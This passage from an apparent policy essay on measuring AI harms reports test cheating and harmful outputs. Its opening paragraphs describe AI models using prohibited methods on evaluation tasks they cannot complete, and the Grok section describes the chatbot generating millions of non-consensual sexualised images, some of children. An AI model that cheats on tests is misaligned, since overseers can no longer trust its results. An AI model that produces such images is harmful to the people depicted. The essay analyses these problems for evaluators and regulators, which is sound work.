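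A model's cheating score could still improve just because the model can do more of the tasks. OpenAI's models seemed more likely to look for prohibited methods when they couldn't finish a task. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of the tasks it can't do honestly and never on the others. If it can do half the tasks in a test, it cheats on 20% of them. A successor that can do 90% cheats on only 4%, even though it is just as likely to cheat when stuck. Users will then give the new model harder work, and the cheating rate will rise again. A tester can guard against this by reporting the rate separately for tasks that the model can't complete, and by including some that no model can.

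Discouraging one kind of failure can also shift models towards another. In the study of 22 models, as warnings against cheating became sterner, the remaining cheating shifted towards methods the models had used less before. Four models cheated more under at least some of the warnings. A rule that counted only the most familiar kind of cheating would have overstated the improvement.

### Making scores useful to regulators

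Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. This makes the tests much harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are realistic or the grading is fair. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing old scenarios once they have replaced them, and by letting a second organisation regrade a random sample of runs. If scores on the published scenarios improved much faster than scores on new private ones, developers would probably be fitting their models to the test.

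It also matters who runs the test. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results. This access matters because outside evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside and before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months.

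The timing of publication can also affect the score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. This delay is sensible when criminals could exploit the flaw, but if only the result after the fix becomes public, every developer will appear to have found its problems in time. Assessors could publish the results from before and after the fix, and test the fixed model on new scenarios to see whether the developer has solved the general problem or only the examples it was shown.

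To establish whether a test predicts harm, someone has to compare its scores with what happens in use. Developers could sample sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files, have outside reviewers count the unwanted deletions, and report the rate per million sessions for each model. If models that scored lower for destructive behaviour on the test also made fewer unwanted deletions, regulators could use the test as an early warning for new models. If a model that failed the test 1% of the time and one that failed it 10% of the time destroyed users' files equally often, regulators should stop using the test to judge this risk, however carefully it was designed.

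## Grok's sexual images: counting before and after an intervention

Outsiders can rarely count what an AI model does in real use, because most people use it in private. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a partial exception. Users could ask its account on X, Musk's social network, to edit a picture, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Several groups counted the images, and X restricted the feature on known dates in January. It has still been hard to measure whether the restrictions reduced harm, although this should be one of the easiest cases in which to do so.

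### Fourteen times as many images

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

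*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing. Most of those people were women. Of the 50,000 posts calling on Grok that Bouchaud collected from the same week, 95% were replies, nearly always to someone else's post, so many of the people in the images had probably never asked Grok for anything.

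Uptake would have been a terrible measure of harm. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

### Three million images, or 1.8 million

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and classified 12,995 as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days gives 3,002,712 sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to 23,338.

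Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a single day's output.

| | Period | What counted | Estimate | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
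| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |

The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour on the day Oh studied. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reports Oh's figure of 6,700 as a daily total, not an hourly rate. A daily total of 6,700 would be about 280 an hour, a thirtieth of the newspaper's conservative average, so the hourly figure is almost certainly right.

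CCDH's main figure has little sampling error because it is based on a sample of 20,000. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for images of children, about 19,000 to 28,000, is much wider relative to the estimate, which is based on only 101 cases.

Classifier errors could matter more. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the model flags. A 95% score could mean 91% precision and 99% recall, which would put the true total at about 2.8 million, or 99% precision and 91% recall, which would put it at about 3.3 million.

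Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH's definition covered photorealistic images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as in sexual positions, and that CCDH didn't look at the users' requests. Its total therefore includes beach pictures that people wanted of themselves and images of women who don't exist. Three million is a reasonable estimate of sexualised images, but nobody knows how many of them showed a real person who hadn't consented.

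### What X restricted, and when

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) includes a timeline. Some sources date X's two restrictions a day earlier than others, perhaps because of time zones.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026 |
| 8 or 9 | X limits image-making by Grok's public account to paying users |
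| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 14 or 15 | X says it has stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothing |

The Commission later opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ofcom's case has moved slowly, and the regulator was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

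The dates are consistent with regulators having forced X to act, but X was also facing public outrage, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores. X's restrictions are a plausible cause of any fall in the number of images, but we can't tell from image counts how much credit regulators deserve for the restrictions.

### How far the images fell

AI Forensics seems to have published the only before-and-after figure that uses the same definition for both periods. It found that the share of Grok's public images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

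This large drop is in the share of images that show people in minimal attire, not in the number of images. Conger and colleagues say that the paid-only rule significantly reduced the number but give no figure. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay, made 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same pace, the total would have fallen by 78%. Combined with the lower share, that would mean about 96% fewer images of people in minimal attire. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace, which may be wrong because some users may have subscribed to keep making images.

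The timing also makes the change hard to explain, because AI Forensics took its second measurement before X announced that it had blocked edits of real people, or at about the same time. X may have introduced the block before announcing it, or paying users may have wanted different pictures. The craze may also have been fading, in which case any restriction would look effective compared with the first week of January. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

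The most careful later count is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which covers 19 February to 27 March. Of 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image, about 3% contained a request for an intimate image of a real person that Grok fulfilled. This doesn't show a 95% fall from CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted what was in the picture, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request. A bikini picture made without such a request could count in January and not in March. The researchers say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common.

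Their study also shows how much a human check can change a count. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, which would have made the rate 5.3%, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. The study excluded another 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer accessible, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of these had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8%.

Another comparison suggests that public image-making shrank. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts calling on Grok asked for an image. In the sample from February and March, Grok made an image in 2.5% of conversations. Requests and finished images are different measures, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain if the volume of images had stayed high.

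Journalists have shown that the abuse continued after X announced its restrictions. Nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it sometimes produced sexualized images even when they said that the person hadn't consented. An NBC News review from April, as reported by NewsX, found dozens of such images on X in a month. Neither finding gives a rate of abuse, because the reporters were looking for cases.

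Grok's public output of sexual images almost certainly fell a great deal in January, but no published count seems to show how much it fell or whether it has stayed down since March. This is partly because researchers lack access to X's data. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the Digital Services Act before the surge, to study Grok's risks, and X refused. They collected posts through ten accounts created for the purpose, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January.

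### Did the images move elsewhere?

A fall in these images on one service doesn't reduce harm if people make them elsewhere instead, which criminologists call displacement. The nearest alternative was Grok's own app and website, which X's restrictions on the public account didn't cover. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, including full nudity and sexual acts. Only xAI knows how many images people make with the app and website. A victim may suffer less from a picture that stays on one man's phone than from one posted under her own photograph, but she is much less likely to find out about it, and he can share it later.

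People can also make sexual images without Grok. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 24,105 sexually explicit AI images and videos of real people on one board of the forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March. More than half showed people who weren't celebrities. Most of the videos and a large share of the images came from open-weight models, which X can't restrict. The board averaged about 590 items a day, compared with at least 200,000 a day from Grok at its peak, so it can't have absorbed much of Grok's volume. This comparison makes Grok's restrictions look slightly more effective than they were, because the 4chan count included only explicit material, while many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis. The 4chan study also began after the restrictions, so it can't show whether anyone had moved there from X.

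To detect displacement, researchers need data from before and after an intervention, and a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had both for an earlier case, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The researchers compared deepfake forums on three other sites with synthetic controls. Each control was a mix of the same site's other pornography forums, weighted to follow the deepfake forum closely before April.

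Activity went up, with one site's deepfake forum getting 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control and the 4chan board getting 3,294 more. The researchers then repeated the analysis on the other forums as if each had been the target. On both sites, the deepfake forum differed most from its predicted activity. This is weaker evidence for 4chan, where only ten forums were compared and the deepfake forum could more easily have ranked first by chance.

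Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mostly moved activity around. Their study is good evidence that the two events didn't suppress deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence of what caused the increase. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have raised deepfake posts without affecting other kinds of pornography, so the comparison group may not have controlled for the most important trend. MrDeepfakes also averaged only about 134 posts a week over its seven years. Unless it was much busier near the end, its former users can't account for 737 extra posts a week on a single site.

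X may have accidentally created a better comparison group for Grok. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X promised a second restriction in January, under which Grok would refuse to generate images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. Users in other countries had the same chatbot, news coverage and fading craze, but not the block. If such images fell by 80% in countries with the block and by 60% elsewhere, the block would have halved the number that would otherwise have remained. Only X has the records for this calculation, and people who disguise their location would make the result less accurate.

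### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers selling, supplying and using these systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It also applies to systems other than dedicated "nudify" apps. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put an AI system on the EU market.

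The January counts are a poor baseline for this ban because, for adults, it covers "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", and many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's three million may fall outside those terms. The boundary isn't settled, since the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Recording how explicit each image is would keep any counts made in the meantime usable whichever boundary is adopted.

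Comparing visits to nudify services from EU countries with visits from elsewhere could give an early sign of whether the ban works. Suppose monthly visits from the EU fall from 10 million to 6 million in a year, while visits from elsewhere fall by 10%, from 20 million to 18 million. Without the ban, EU visits would presumably have fallen by 10% too, to 9 million, so the ban appears to have cut them by a third. But if a million of the remaining visits recorded as coming from elsewhere are really from Europeans using software that hides their location, true EU visits are 7 million, visits from elsewhere have fallen by 15%, and the ban's apparent effect drops to about 18%. Traffic data also misses people who make images on their own computers.

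Reports to hotlines measure the harm more directly, but a well-publicised ban could increase them by encouraging more victims to come forward. Hotlines could partly correct for this by recording, where possible, when each image was made and with which tool, and by counting victims separately from copies. A fall in the number of victims of newly made images would be a good sign, particularly if reports of older images held steady.

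Regulators could also repeat the reporters' test every month. Testers would send the same requests to the same list of services, from inside and outside the EU, using photographs of consenting adults. This would show within weeks whether providers had installed safeguards that work. It would measure compliance, though, and the worst services might change their names.

Only a survey of potential victims would detect the harm regardless of which tool people used. If 2% of secondary school pupils said that someone had made a sexual AI image of them in the past year, anonymous surveys of about 2,300 pupils in each of two years would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. The surveys would miss victims who never found out about the images. The first survey would have to happen almost immediately, because with each month of delay the baseline would include more of the ban's effect.

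The records that the Commission ordered X to keep may already provide a better baseline for Grok. They could show how many images Grok made before and after each restriction, perhaps including private ones. The order expires on 31 December 2026, four weeks after the start of the ban, unless the Commission extends it.
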